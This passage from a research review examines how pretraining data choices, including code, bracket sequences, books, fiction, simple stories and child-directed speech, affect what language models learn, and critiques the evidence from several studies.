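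Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, and scores on MATH by 23.17%. Programming scores fell by about 1%. GSM8K scores fell by 6.29%, perhaps because its simple problems don't need such elaborate solutions. The selected solutions were about five times as long as those in a standard collection, so their length and detail could explain part of the gain.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Neither set of experiments compared different kinds of ordinary text, but Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) did in *MobileLLM-R1*. They were developing small reasoning models at Meta, the largest with 950 million parameters. They trained one model on a full set of text collections and others with a single collection missing. To stop the biggest collection from dominating, they sampled tokens from each with equal probability and repeated no examples. They compared the models throughout training, so the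 remaining collections presumably supplied more tokens to replace those from the missing one.

They measured the loss on sample passages about code, mathematics and general knowledge, and calculated each collection's contribution as

contribution = loss without the collection − loss with it

A positive number means the collection helped. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, made the largest contribution in all three areas. StarCoder, a collection of code, helped with both code and mathematics. OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped with code less than StarCoder helped with mathematics. Wikipedia contributed little to mathematics or code but was useful for factual knowledge.

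Zhao, Chang and colleagues attribute the value of the educational pages to their breadth, which connects different subjects. This fits Prystawski and colleagues' account, in which overlapping documents supply the links in a chain of reasoning. If that account is right, a broad collection of explanatory pages might help a model reason about mathematics even if few of the pages contain mathematics.

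However, the measurements probably favour FineWeb-Edu, because the researchers chose the sample passages partly with the classifier that had selected FineWeb-Edu's pages, and took some of the general-knowledge passages from FineWeb-Edu itself. Some of the mathematics passages came from AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical code, which may be why StarCoder helped with them. A lower loss on such passages doesn't guarantee more correct answers, so this result is compatible with the finding that standalone programs can lower mathematics scores.

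The finished MobileLLM-R1 models show that careful selection of text can greatly reduce the training needed. The largest was pretrained on 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and matched or beat that model on several reasoning tests. Post-training also contributed to those scores, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

### Brackets and memory

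Code and mathematics carry both knowledge and structure, so adding or removing them changes both. Procedural data avoids this problem because it comes from a simple algorithm or formal grammar and has no subject matter.

The best-known example is the Dyck sequence, a string of brackets in which every opening bracket has a partner and the most recently opened bracket always closes first:

`( [ ] { ( ) } )`

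Suppose a model has read `( [ ] { ( )` and the next symbol is a closing bracket. The first round bracket and the curly bracket are still open. The curly bracket opened later, so the next symbol must be `}`. The preceding symbol, `)`, isn't enough to determine this. The model needs an ordered list of the open brackets, where each bracket is added to the end when it opens and removed from the end when it closes. Computer scientists call such a list a stack.

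With four equally common kinds of bracket, a model that keeps the list of open brackets can predict which kind can close next, while a model with no record of them has to divide its probability among all four. The list therefore lowers the loss by ln 4, or about 1.39, at each closing bracket. Half the symbols are closing brackets, so the average reduction is about 0.69 per token. In the earlier example of a novel, keeping track of who knew what lowered the loss by about 0.0014 per token. Training therefore rewards remembering about 500 times more strongly in the bracket sequence, although what the model has to remember is much simpler.

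A variant called Shuffle Dyck allows brackets to cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. A model can then determine which brackets may close by counting the open brackets of each kind, without tracking the order in which they opened.

### What small models learn from brackets

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gave very small two-layer models a warm-up on procedural data before training them on a separate task. In the recall task, a model reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must then give the value of one marker when it reappears. Models without a warm-up reached 11.3% accuracy, while models that had first learned to predict nested brackets of four kinds reached 98.3%. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within each bracket sequence, accuracy dropped to 10.3%, so the benefit depended on the order of the brackets and not merely on extra training.

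They also had the model predict each new row of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. Under Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. Its next value is 1 unless the cell and its two neighbours are all 1, or the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. If the cells beyond the ends count as 0, the row 00010 becomes 00110, then 01110, then 11010.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. In reversed addition, the digits run from right to left, so the model can compute each carry before the digit that depends on it.

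| Warm-up | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3% | 52.7% | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 96.9% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| Crossing brackets, 4 kinds | 7.3% | 54.5% | 87.8% | 61.0% |
| Rule 110 | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.1% | 76.9% |

Training on one type of bracket sequence let the models almost solve the recall task but made them worse at every other task in the table. Sequences with sixteen kinds of bracket were more useful overall. Training on Rule 110 sequences did not change recall but may have helped with addition. Results for reversed addition varied so much between runs that a difference of 15 points could be chance. Each kind of sequence seems to train particular operations, and an operation that helps with one task can interfere with another.

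Much of the benefit for recall was in the attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another. After a warm-up on copying sequences, models averaged only 18.8% on recall. When the researchers kept the attention layers from the warm-up and reset the other layers, the average rose to 99.0%. The models had learned to find and copy an earlier item, but the other layers had come to interfere with recall.

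Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models on procedural data before training them on real text. After 2.1 million procedural tokens, one model reached the usual loss on web text with 55% of the usual 655 million tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, 82 million procedural tokens replaced 2.1 billion tokens of web text. The effect on question answering was much smaller. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and from 27.6% to 28.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing would give about 25% on both.

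### Larger models and longer training

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether such gains last. Pre-pretraining is a warm-up on artificial sequences before pretraining on ordinary text. They trained models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters for 500 steps on crossing brackets, then on 21 billion tokens from one of four mixtures of real text. Control models spent those 500 steps on ordinary text instead.

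The warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten tests by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points at the three sizes, while the control changed it by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2. The warm-up helped even when the mixture already contained code and mathematics. In one set of runs, the gain stayed at about 2 points when the share of mathematics rose from 1.3% to 17%.

Some gain also remained after much longer training. With 3 billion parameters, a model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of real text, while one trained without them needed 84 billion to reach 62.0. At 7 billion parameters the average gain was only 0.6 points, though that model had seen fewer tokens relative to its size. Most of the comparisons use a single run per setting, so the smallest differences may be noise.

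Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a warm-up on brackets mainly helps a model retrieve earlier material. They tested 12 combinations of three model sizes and four mixtures. When the models had to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text, their loss fell in all 12 combinations, and in seven the improvement was larger than its variation during training. Earlier researchers thought that brackets helped because sentences also contain nested parts, such as a clause inside another clause. If so, the warm-up should also have improved grammar. But on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the average improvement was larger than its variation in only one combination.

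Artificial sequences without brackets can also help. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces a hand-written rule like Rule 110. A warm-up on the automaton's successive states raised the average score of the 3-billion-parameter models by 1.2 points, close to the 1.3 from crossing brackets. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) had reported improvements of up to 6% in language modelling from 164 million tokens of automaton data, in models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters. In those experiments, a warm-up on automaton data helped more than one on 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text.

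In a task called Set, the model repeats a list without the duplicates, so 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. Training on Set lowered the average score by 7.2 points, although Jiang and colleagues had found it among the most useful tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set only requires keeping track of which items have appeared, while the successful tasks require finding a particular earlier position.

That explanation isn't fully convincing. A model does have to find its place in the list to repeat it in order, whereas it needs only counts to handle crossing brackets. The length of the warm-up may matter more. Jiang and colleagues usually used a few million tokens and found that too much training on Set reduced its benefit. At the batch size Yamaguchi and colleagues give, 500 steps is about a billion tokens.

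*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that, when natural text was scarce, repeating it worked better than starting with any of the artificial sequences it tested. Models that started with artificial sequences gradually lost what they had learned from them once training on natural text began. Removing one element of the usual training recipe also improved the models without this warm-up enough to match those with it, so some published gains may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. The study leaves open whether artificial data could help if developers used it other than at the start of training.

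### The part of reasoning that the sequences supply

Training can improve a model's ability at a task without lowering its loss on ordinary text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to track the contents of a stack, using as little as 1% of the pretraining tokens. These models predicted ordinary text about as well as models without this warm-up, but scored up to 3.9 points higher on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

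The advantage persisted through billions of tokens of ordinary text. Warm-up data based on a queue, in which the first item to enter is the first to leave, didn't produce the same gains. Mixing the stack data into ordinary text was far less effective than putting it first, and adding it after pretraining gave no benefit. These results are the most direct evidence that artificial sequences help with reasoning, since the questions require intermediate steps. But the models were small, and with a gain of 3.9 points, most of the ability still came from the other text.

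A model appears to learn operations from the sequences, such as finding an earlier item, copying it and keeping several items in order. It needs these to use its own intermediate steps. In the earlier example of the snowbound depot, it would have to write that the pass is probably closed and then refer back to that statement when predicting a late delivery. But it cannot learn from brackets that snow closes mountain passes, or that the state of the pass is worth considering. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models also needed real text to make use of the operations. When they removed web text and left only code and mathematics, the average gain from the brackets fell to 0.2 points.

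*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) shows how two other kinds of training text, facts and worked examples, depend on each other. The model has to answer questions like "Who employs Anna's sister's teacher?" (an invented example) by following a chain of relationships between people. Some training documents state single facts, such as who Anna's sister is, and others work through a whole chain. The researchers varied the proportions of the two and kept certain facts out of the worked examples, though the model could still learn those facts from the single statements.

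Each test question required at least one fact that had been kept out of the worked examples. Models trained on a mixture of plain facts and worked examples did better than models trained on either alone. Questions that chained four relationships needed a larger share of plain facts in the mixture than questions that chained two or three. Keeping more facts out of the worked examples lowered the best score that any mixture reached, so the models did not apply the method equally well to everything they knew. Bracket sequences contain neither the facts nor examples of working from a question to an answer. A model has to get both from text that is about something, although later reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of writing out steps.

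## Training with and without books and fiction

Researchers can remove code from a corpus fairly cleanly because programs look so different from other text. Stories are much harder to remove, since people tell them in reviews, blogs and forum threads as well as in novels. Researchers who delete the novels therefore measure what novels add to the remaining stories, and the result depends on how many remain.

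### Where stories are found

In their Dolma survey, Johnson and colleagues scored three-sentence passages on twelve features. Five describe the characters: how far the passage adopts someone's perspective, how central feelings are, how central thoughts are, whether anyone's condition changes, and whether there is conflict. Four describe the setting, including how firmly the passage fixes a time and place. The last three measure how many events there are and how often one follows or causes another.

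People annotated 400 passages, and a language model labelled tens of thousands more. The researchers then trained two small classifiers on the model's labels and used them to score about 13 million passages. On the features of character and setting, the classifiers' agreement with the human annotators averaged 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Scores on the five character features clustered close to 1, the bottom of a five-point scale, even though about three-quarters of the passages came from a pool that another classifier had already labelled as likely to be narrative. Web text often gives dates and place names but rarely shows what events were like for the people involved. This supports half of Elkins's argument for fiction, the claim that ordinary text contains little about people's inner lives.

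The survey gives less support to the other half of the idea, that novels are the place to find such material. Reddit and Project Gutenberg's old books both scored high on perspective and conflict, while Wikipedia scored high only on placing events in time. When the researchers grouped documents by format, creative writing scored high on perspective, but so did personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Writing about crime and law contained plenty of conflict but seldom took anyone's point of view.

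Removing a whole source is an imprecise way to change how much narrative a model sees, because documents from one source varied almost as much on these features as documents across the whole corpus. However, three-sentence passages can't capture what is special about novel-length stories, and the scores don't measure the text's effect on a model.

### Adding novels to Wikipedia

To find out what novels change, Roland and So trained one BERT model on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels. The comparison is therefore between 500 million words of novels and the same amount of additional Wikipedia text. They decided against training a model on novels alone because much of what it learned would be ordinary English, which it could also learn from Wikipedia.

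In the test, each model predicted words hidden one at a time in articles and novels that neither had been trained on.

| Test | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, unseen Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Correct guesses, unseen novels | 54% | 66% |
| Loss, unseen Wikipedia articles | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Loss, unseen novels | 2.38 | 1.66 |

Training with novels lowered the loss on the novels by about 0.71 nats per word, or 1.03 bits. Each bit doubles the probability given to the hidden word, so the model trained with novels gave that word about twice the probability, as a geometric average. On Wikipedia, it gave the hidden word a probability only about 15% lower.

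As expected, training on novels helped the model predict novels. On Wikipedia, the model with novels did worse overall but better on about thirty words, including the pronouns *you*, *she*, *him* and *them*, the modal verbs *could* and *would*, the verbs *know* and *want*, and words common in dialogue, such as *asks*. It did worse on personal names, and *michelle* and *ronnie* were among the five words with the largest losses. Roland and So point out that a pronoun refers to somebody the text has already introduced, and conclude that fiction improved the model's ability to track who is who through a passage.

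A simpler explanation is that novels contain these words more often. A model trained on many more examples of *you* may predict it better without keeping track of characters. The list also includes *eldest*, *scorer* and the pound and euro signs, which have little to do with following a character. A stronger test would hide pronouns in scenes with both a man and a woman and count how often the model chose correctly between *he* and *she*.

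Roland and So also had each model write sentences. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, chart positions and a bird's nest. About half of the other model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions. This shows that the novels changed the model's style, but a model can imitate dialogue without understanding the speakers.

Roland and So's last experiment comes closest to character modelling. They searched unseen novels for the passages where training on fiction had improved prediction most, and kept the one with the largest improvement from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and takes it as a sign that he wants to argue. A model that connects expressions with intentions should be better at predicting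 what he says next. But a clenched jaw is also a stock phrase in romance. Roland and So also did not count how many randomly chosen passages would have more than one character and come from a turning point. Many might, since popular fiction is full of such scenes.

The experiment is further limited because the researchers used BERT, an old type of model, and did not test reasoning or theory of mind. They also replaced the novels with Wikipedia, which scored low on perspective and conflict in the Dolma survey. Forum threads might have taught the model much of what it learned from the novels.

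### Removing books from a broader corpus

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested models by asking them questions rather than having them predict hidden words. They grouped the 22 sources of the Pile, an open corpus, into nine domains. They trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus and nine more on the corpus minus one domain each, without replacing the removed text. They then trained each model further on one set of questions and answers and tested it on 27 other question sets.

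The table shows how five of the removals changed the scores, with the model trained on everything set at zero.

| Domain removed | Share of the data | Average of all questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −6.5 |
| OpenWeb, a smaller collection of web pages | 7% | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| PubMed (biomedical text) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.9 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −5.8 |
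| Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages | 27% | −4.8 | −8.0 |

Removing the books lowered the average more than any other removal except that of Common Crawl, which is about four times larger than the books. The loss of text alone can't explain this, because removing more than twice as much code and mathematics made almost no difference. Books therefore seem unusually valuable for their size in a corpus of this kind.

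The common-sense scores are weak evidence that books teach a model about everyday life. All nine removals lowered these scores, and removing biomedical text lowered them almost as much as removing books. Biomedical text is an unlikely source of common sense. A more likely explanation is that the one model trained on everything happened to do well on these questions, which would make all the others look worse. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance. The score on questions about books even rose slightly, by 1.0, when the model was trained without books.

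Books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other domains. Removing them reduced toxic output more than removing any other domain did, but it also made the models slightly worse at recognising toxic language.

None of these results is specific to fiction, because the researchers treated books as a single domain.

### Making a finished model forget books

Retraining a large model for every source is expensive. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried instead to erase one source at a time from Llama-2-7B, a finished model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

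1. They train the model in reverse on text from the source, shifting its parameters to make that text harder to predict.
2. Whenever its predictions of other text get worse, they switch to ordinary training on other text until it recovers.
3. They stop when the model finds the source as hard to predict as the original model found a scrambled version of it, with short runs of words in random order.

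They first tried this on Wikipedia's mathematics pages and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5.6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on the mathematics pages, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics and from 5.4 to 6.1 on history. The erasure was therefore reasonably selective, though it affected physics, which is closer to mathematics, more than history.

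The researchers then repeated the procedure with 48 sets of text and gave the resulting models 31 tests. They class books as "high-impact data" because making a model forget them affected many abilities, including understanding text, answering questions that need knowledge, passing exams and handling long documents. This broadly agrees with Longpre and colleagues' average result, though the methods are quite different.

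However, the stopping point probably exaggerates the effect. A model that was never trained on novels can still predict much of a novel's text from its general knowledge of English. Roland and So's Wikipedia model, for example, correctly predicted 54% of the hidden words in novels. Training a model until it predicts books no better than scrambled text removes that general knowledge too, and retraining on other sources may not restore all of it. A collection of varied, ordinary prose could look important for this reason alone. Forgetting books may therefore do more damage than never training on them.

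### Separating fiction from nonfiction

In Norway, organisations representing publishers asked for compensation if developers trained language models on their material, and the government asked the National Library to find out what that material contributed. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting experiment. It started with a model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of mostly Norwegian text. This base corpus contained web pages, code, government documents and older books and newspapers, but none of the restricted works from publishers.

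They then trained copies of the model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different set of copyrighted works. One set contained 117,319 works of fiction and another contained 359,979 works of nonfiction. They tested the models on 28 tasks, which they grouped into nine skills scored out of 100.

| Skill | Base model | After fiction | After nonfiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is favourable | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
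| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Norwegian grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Variety and readability of its writing | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| Total | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 |

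Fiction lowered the total score by 1.4%, while nonfiction raised it by 3.2%. De la Rosa and colleagues conclude that fiction seems to be detrimental, but the individual scores make this less clear. Nonfiction's entire advantage over the base model came from Norwegian grammar and idiom, where the tests include placing commas and correcting errors. If that skill were left out of the total, the nonfiction model would score slightly below the base model, and the fiction model would still come last.

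The losses after training on fiction may have more to do with the extra training than with the fiction. The researchers trained nine models on different sets of books and newspapers, and all nine got worse at reading comprehension and summarising. Reading comprehension fell further after nonfiction than after fiction. Long training on a narrow range of text may have made the models forget some of what they had learned from the broader corpus. The researchers could have checked this by training a tenth model for the same 10,000 steps on more of the base text, but they did not.

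The nonfiction collection also held more text, with 12.4 billion words to the fiction collection's 5.3 billion. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the fiction model trained on each book more than twice as often. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

Common-sense reasoning scores showed the opposite pattern. Fiction raised them by 1.5 points, nonfiction by 0.8, and books of any genre translated into Norwegian by 3.5, while newspapers lowered them by 2.1. This is what one would expect if stories helped a model learn how everyday life works, but the differences are small and come from single runs. The model trained with fiction also wrote the most varied text.

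None of the 28 tasks tests understanding of what a character believes or why someone in a story acted as they did. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for new tests of plot understanding and creative writing. Until someone runs such tests on similar models, the Norwegian result shows only that fiction was a poor choice for improving scores on these tasks.

The experiment also suggests that copyrighted text adds less to a model already trained on a lot of text. The researchers trained another pair of models from scratch, one on the base corpus and one on a version that added copyrighted books and newspapers and more web text. The larger corpus raised the total by 27.9 points. When they started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the gain was only 2.7 points. Mistral's original training data, which its developers did not publish, may already have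 been extensive enough or may have included similar books. For the models trained from scratch, further training on nearly 5,000 instructions with replies also narrowed the gap to 13.0 points.

### What developers' choices reveal

The best-known evidence that books are valuable comes from developers' behaviour. Elkins cites the extra weight that OpenAI gave two book collections in GPT-3's training mixture. A model trains more often on text from a source whose weight exceeds its share of the available tokens. If, hypothetically, books made up 4% of the available tokens and 16% of the mixture, the model would train on each book about four times as often as on an average document.

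That weight reflects what OpenAI expected books to do, and other developers made different choices. Longpre and colleagues list the training mixtures of seventeen models, in which books made up 20% of the text for Google's GLaM and 13% for its PaLM, but only 4.5% for LLaMA. GPT-2, which OpenAI released between the first GPT and GPT-3, was trained on web pages alone. A working language model therefore doesn't need a collection of books, although those web pages presumably contained some stories.

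Records in the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* describe books as more important than web data. They also show that Meta's plan to use pirated books reached senior executives and that somebody identified as "MZ" approved it. One engineer had objected that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The court later granted Meta partial summary judgment on the named authors' claim about copying for training. Claims about how Meta obtained and allegedly shared the files were still before the court in July 2026.

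These records are good evidence that people at Meta believed books would improve their models. They are much weaker evidence about fiction, since most titles in Books3, one of the collections Meta used, are nonfiction.

### Remembering a book and learning from it

A model trained on a novel may have learned only what the novel says. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) measured how well commercial models remember individual books. They took up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, hid the one proper name in each passage and asked the model to supply it. In "Stay gold, [MASK], stay gold", for example, the answer is Ponyboy. The name can't be inferred from the sentence, and people score 0% on similar tasks. The models averaged between 4% and 16%.

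About half of the books were in Books3. Comparing the two halves directly would be misleading, because pirates may have preferred popular books, which are also covered by reviews and summaries in the training data. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication, which helps predict whether a book is in Books3 because the collection has many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018. If, after accounting for popularity, the year affects a model's memory of a book only through Books3, they can estimate the effect of the collection by comparing books from different years.

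By this estimate, a book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 23%. The relative gain was 21% for GPT-4o and between 7% and 9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no measurable gain. The effect was largest for books with few reviews, whose text is unlikely to appear elsewhere in a model's training data.

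The assumption about publication years may not hold. Books from the 2010s may also have attracted more online discussion than older ones, which review counts do not fully capture. For the most popular books, the estimated effect of Books3 was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling. This may mean that the years differ in some other way. Still, the models did better on books from the years that Books3 covers well, which suggests that their developers trained them on Books3 or something similar.

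Recalling a character's name is different from modelling the character. A reader who understands Ponyboy from the surrounding lines still can't work out his name from them. A model may also recall the name without representing what he wants. Jia and Nagaraj describe their test as a narrow measure of performance, and most of the books with a listed genre were nonfiction. The smaller Llama model's result also doesn't show that it learned nothing from books. A small model may forget particular passages but keep general patterns learned from thousands of them.

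Pronouns are a better test of those general patterns, since a reader can often work out who *she* is from the passage alone. Roland and So's model improved on pronouns and got worse on some names, which suggests that its gains on Wikipedia did not come from memorising particular people. To limit how much memory could help in the fiction tests, they kept a random tenth of the novels out of training. But they chose those novels by title rather than by author, so the training data may have included earlier books about some of the same characters.

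## Models raised on dialogue, simple stories or historical text

A restricted corpus limits a model to one kind of text, whereas removing novels from a varied corpus leaves many other stories in place. If a model trained on a restricted corpus acquires an ability, that kind of text was enough to teach it. The result may also show that another kind is unnecessary. For example, a model that learned to program from old newspapers alone would not have needed code in its training data.

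When a model trained on a restricted corpus fails a test, the result is harder to interpret than a success. The corpus may have lacked something essential, but it may also have been too short, the model may have been too small, or the test may have used words the model had never seen. Most restricted corpora are tiny by current standards, so these other explanations usually need checking.

### Stories for three-year-olds

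In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) investigated why small language models wrote so badly. Models of about 125 million parameters, trained on broad collections of text, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that the text was too varied for such small models.

TinyStories is a corpus of short stories that two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote in words a three-year-old would understand. Simple requests for stories produced very repetitive results, so each request named three words to include, drawn at random from a list of about 1,500, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. A request for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a bad ending produced a story about a girl who decorates her room in an old house until a storm brings down the roof.

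Eldan and Li trained models of about 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories and had them complete about 50 story openings. GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten. One of the best models scored 8.6 for grammar and 9.3 for consistency with the opening. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on web pages, scored 6.4 and 6.0. The comparison favours the small models because the test asked for the kind of story they were trained on, but it shows that a very small model can write coherently.

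Some of the prompts tested abilities closer to reasoning and character modelling. In one, Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the prompt ends "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million parameters wrote that she asked her father for a cat. Eldan and Li regard such problems as reasoning by elimination. But a child might well ask her father for the dog, so the prompt is a poor test of logic.

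In another prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says she is Jane and asks their names. The 33-million-parameter model had Alice introduce herself and Jack correctly. A 21-million-parameter model with only one layer had Jack introduce himself as Jane. The one-layer model failed every prompt that required tracking context, though it answered some factual ones correctly. Simple stories therefore seem sufficient to teach a model with enough layers who is who in a short scene, which is a small part of character modelling.

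However, models trained on enormous corpora wrote these stories, so the results don't show that the same number of human-written stories would work as well.

### Easy to read or easy to predict

Later researchers often attributed the success of TinyStories to its simple language, and some drew a parallel with how children learn. Eldan and Li had not made a strong claim of this kind. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested the simple-language explanation in *Readability ≠ Learnability* by making two collections of stories that differed mainly in reading level.

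An open Llama model produced a children's collection using the TinyStories recipe. For the adult collection, the recipe kept the same plot features but changed the intended reader and replaced the children's vocabulary with words from preparation for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. A standard readability formula put the children's stories at about second-grade level and the adult stories between ninth and tenth grade. Each collection contained about a billion tokens.

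The researchers then trained models of up to 33 million parameters on each collection and had a larger Llama model score the coherence of their writing. When continuing adult stories, the largest model trained on them was about as coherent as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so simple language was not necessary for coherent writing. Models trained on the adult stories also improved sooner, scoring above 85 after one pass through the text. The adult stories themselves were more coherent than the children's stories, at 94.4 compared with 89.5, which may partly explain the earlier improvement.

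Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that statistical simplicity matters more. They measured it by counting distinct n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. If each word is one token, "once upon a" is a 3-gram. A collection that keeps reusing the same runs has fewer distinct ones and is easier to predict. They compared this count with a measure of how well models learned from each collection:

learnability = coherence of the model's writing / coherence of its training text

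A model that scored 45 after training on text that scored 90 would have a learnability of 0.5. Learnability was close to 1 for models trained on the machine-written collections and much lower for those trained on ordinary web text, even though the adult stories and the web pages were about equally hard to read.

The evidence against reading level is convincing because the two story collections were otherwise so similar. Statistical simplicity has weaker support because the collections with few distinct n-grams were all machine-written, and were also cleaner and more coherent than the web pages. A better test would vary repetition while keeping the source and quality of the text the same.

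The models' abilities were also narrow, and largely limited to writing more stories of the kind they were trained on. Those trained on adult stories became much less coherent when continuing children's stories, and performance usually dropped when the test stories came from a different collection. The models were not simply copying, though, since many of the short runs of tokens they wrote never appeared in their training text.

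### The words a child hears

Children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while many large language models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits models to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. Its corpus combines speech to children with other conversation, children's books and Wikipedia. Entrants mainly compete on training methods, but researchers also use datasets of this size to compare kinds of training text.

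*Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models* (Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 160 million tokens of either the BabyLM mixture or TinyStories. On the grammar test BLiMP, models trained on the mixture scored 71% to 73%, and models trained on the stories scored 61% to 63%. The story-trained models stopped improving after about 64 million tokens. On seven tests of language understanding, the average difference was about 2 points or less, though every model received further training for each test, which may have narrowed the difference. Simple stories are enough for a model to learn to write fluently, but they leave gaps in its grammar that a varied corpus of the same size partly fills.

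Speech to children looked more promising as training text. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues reported that a small model trained on 5 million words of it did as well on Zorro as a standard model trained on 30 billion words of adult text. Zorro is a test that resembles BLiMP but uses words that children commonly hear.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden tokens, to compare five corpora of about 29 million words each. The table gives accuracy on Zorro, where guessing would score 50%, and the correlation between model and human ratings of how similar words are in meaning.

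| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Word meaning, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa | Word meaning, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Machine-written conversations with children | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

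Training on recorded conversations with children gave both types of model their lowest scores for word meaning, and was no better than training on Wikipedia for grammar. Training on subtitles, which are also mostly dialogue, gave slightly better grammar scores than Wikipedia. The machine-written conversations also gave good results, but they included children up to the age of 15 and averaged about 13 words per utterance, compared with 4 in the recordings. These results may be due more to fuller and more varied sentences than to dialogue.

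Ordering the training conversations by the children's age made little difference. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on grammar when it trained on conversations with the youngest children first, and 77.6% with those conversations last. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the grammar score by about 1 point for GPT-2 and 2.4 for RoBERTa, so the models learned a little from how one turn follows another.

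### Questions and familiar words

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the earlier result on Zorro in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*. For English, they trained models on 4.3 million words of either speech to children or Wikipedia. The next-token model trained on speech scored 76% on Zorro, and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 69%. Both scored 61% on BLiMP.

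The speech-trained model's advantage on Zorro came partly from items involving questions, and questions make up 40% of the English speech corpus. On a test of subject-verb agreement, it scored 60%, while the model trained on Wikipedia scored 71%. It was also 16 points behind in French and 12 points behind in German.

A model may also do better on a grammar test because it has seen the words more often. The word "daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the speech corpus and 5 times in the Wikipedia sample, while "president" occurs 49 times in the speech corpus and 1,473 times in the Wikipedia sample. A test sentence containing either word therefore favours the model trained on the corpus where that word is more common. New tests used only words that both models had seen, including common and rare ones from each corpus. Speech to children still gave no advantage in learning grammar.

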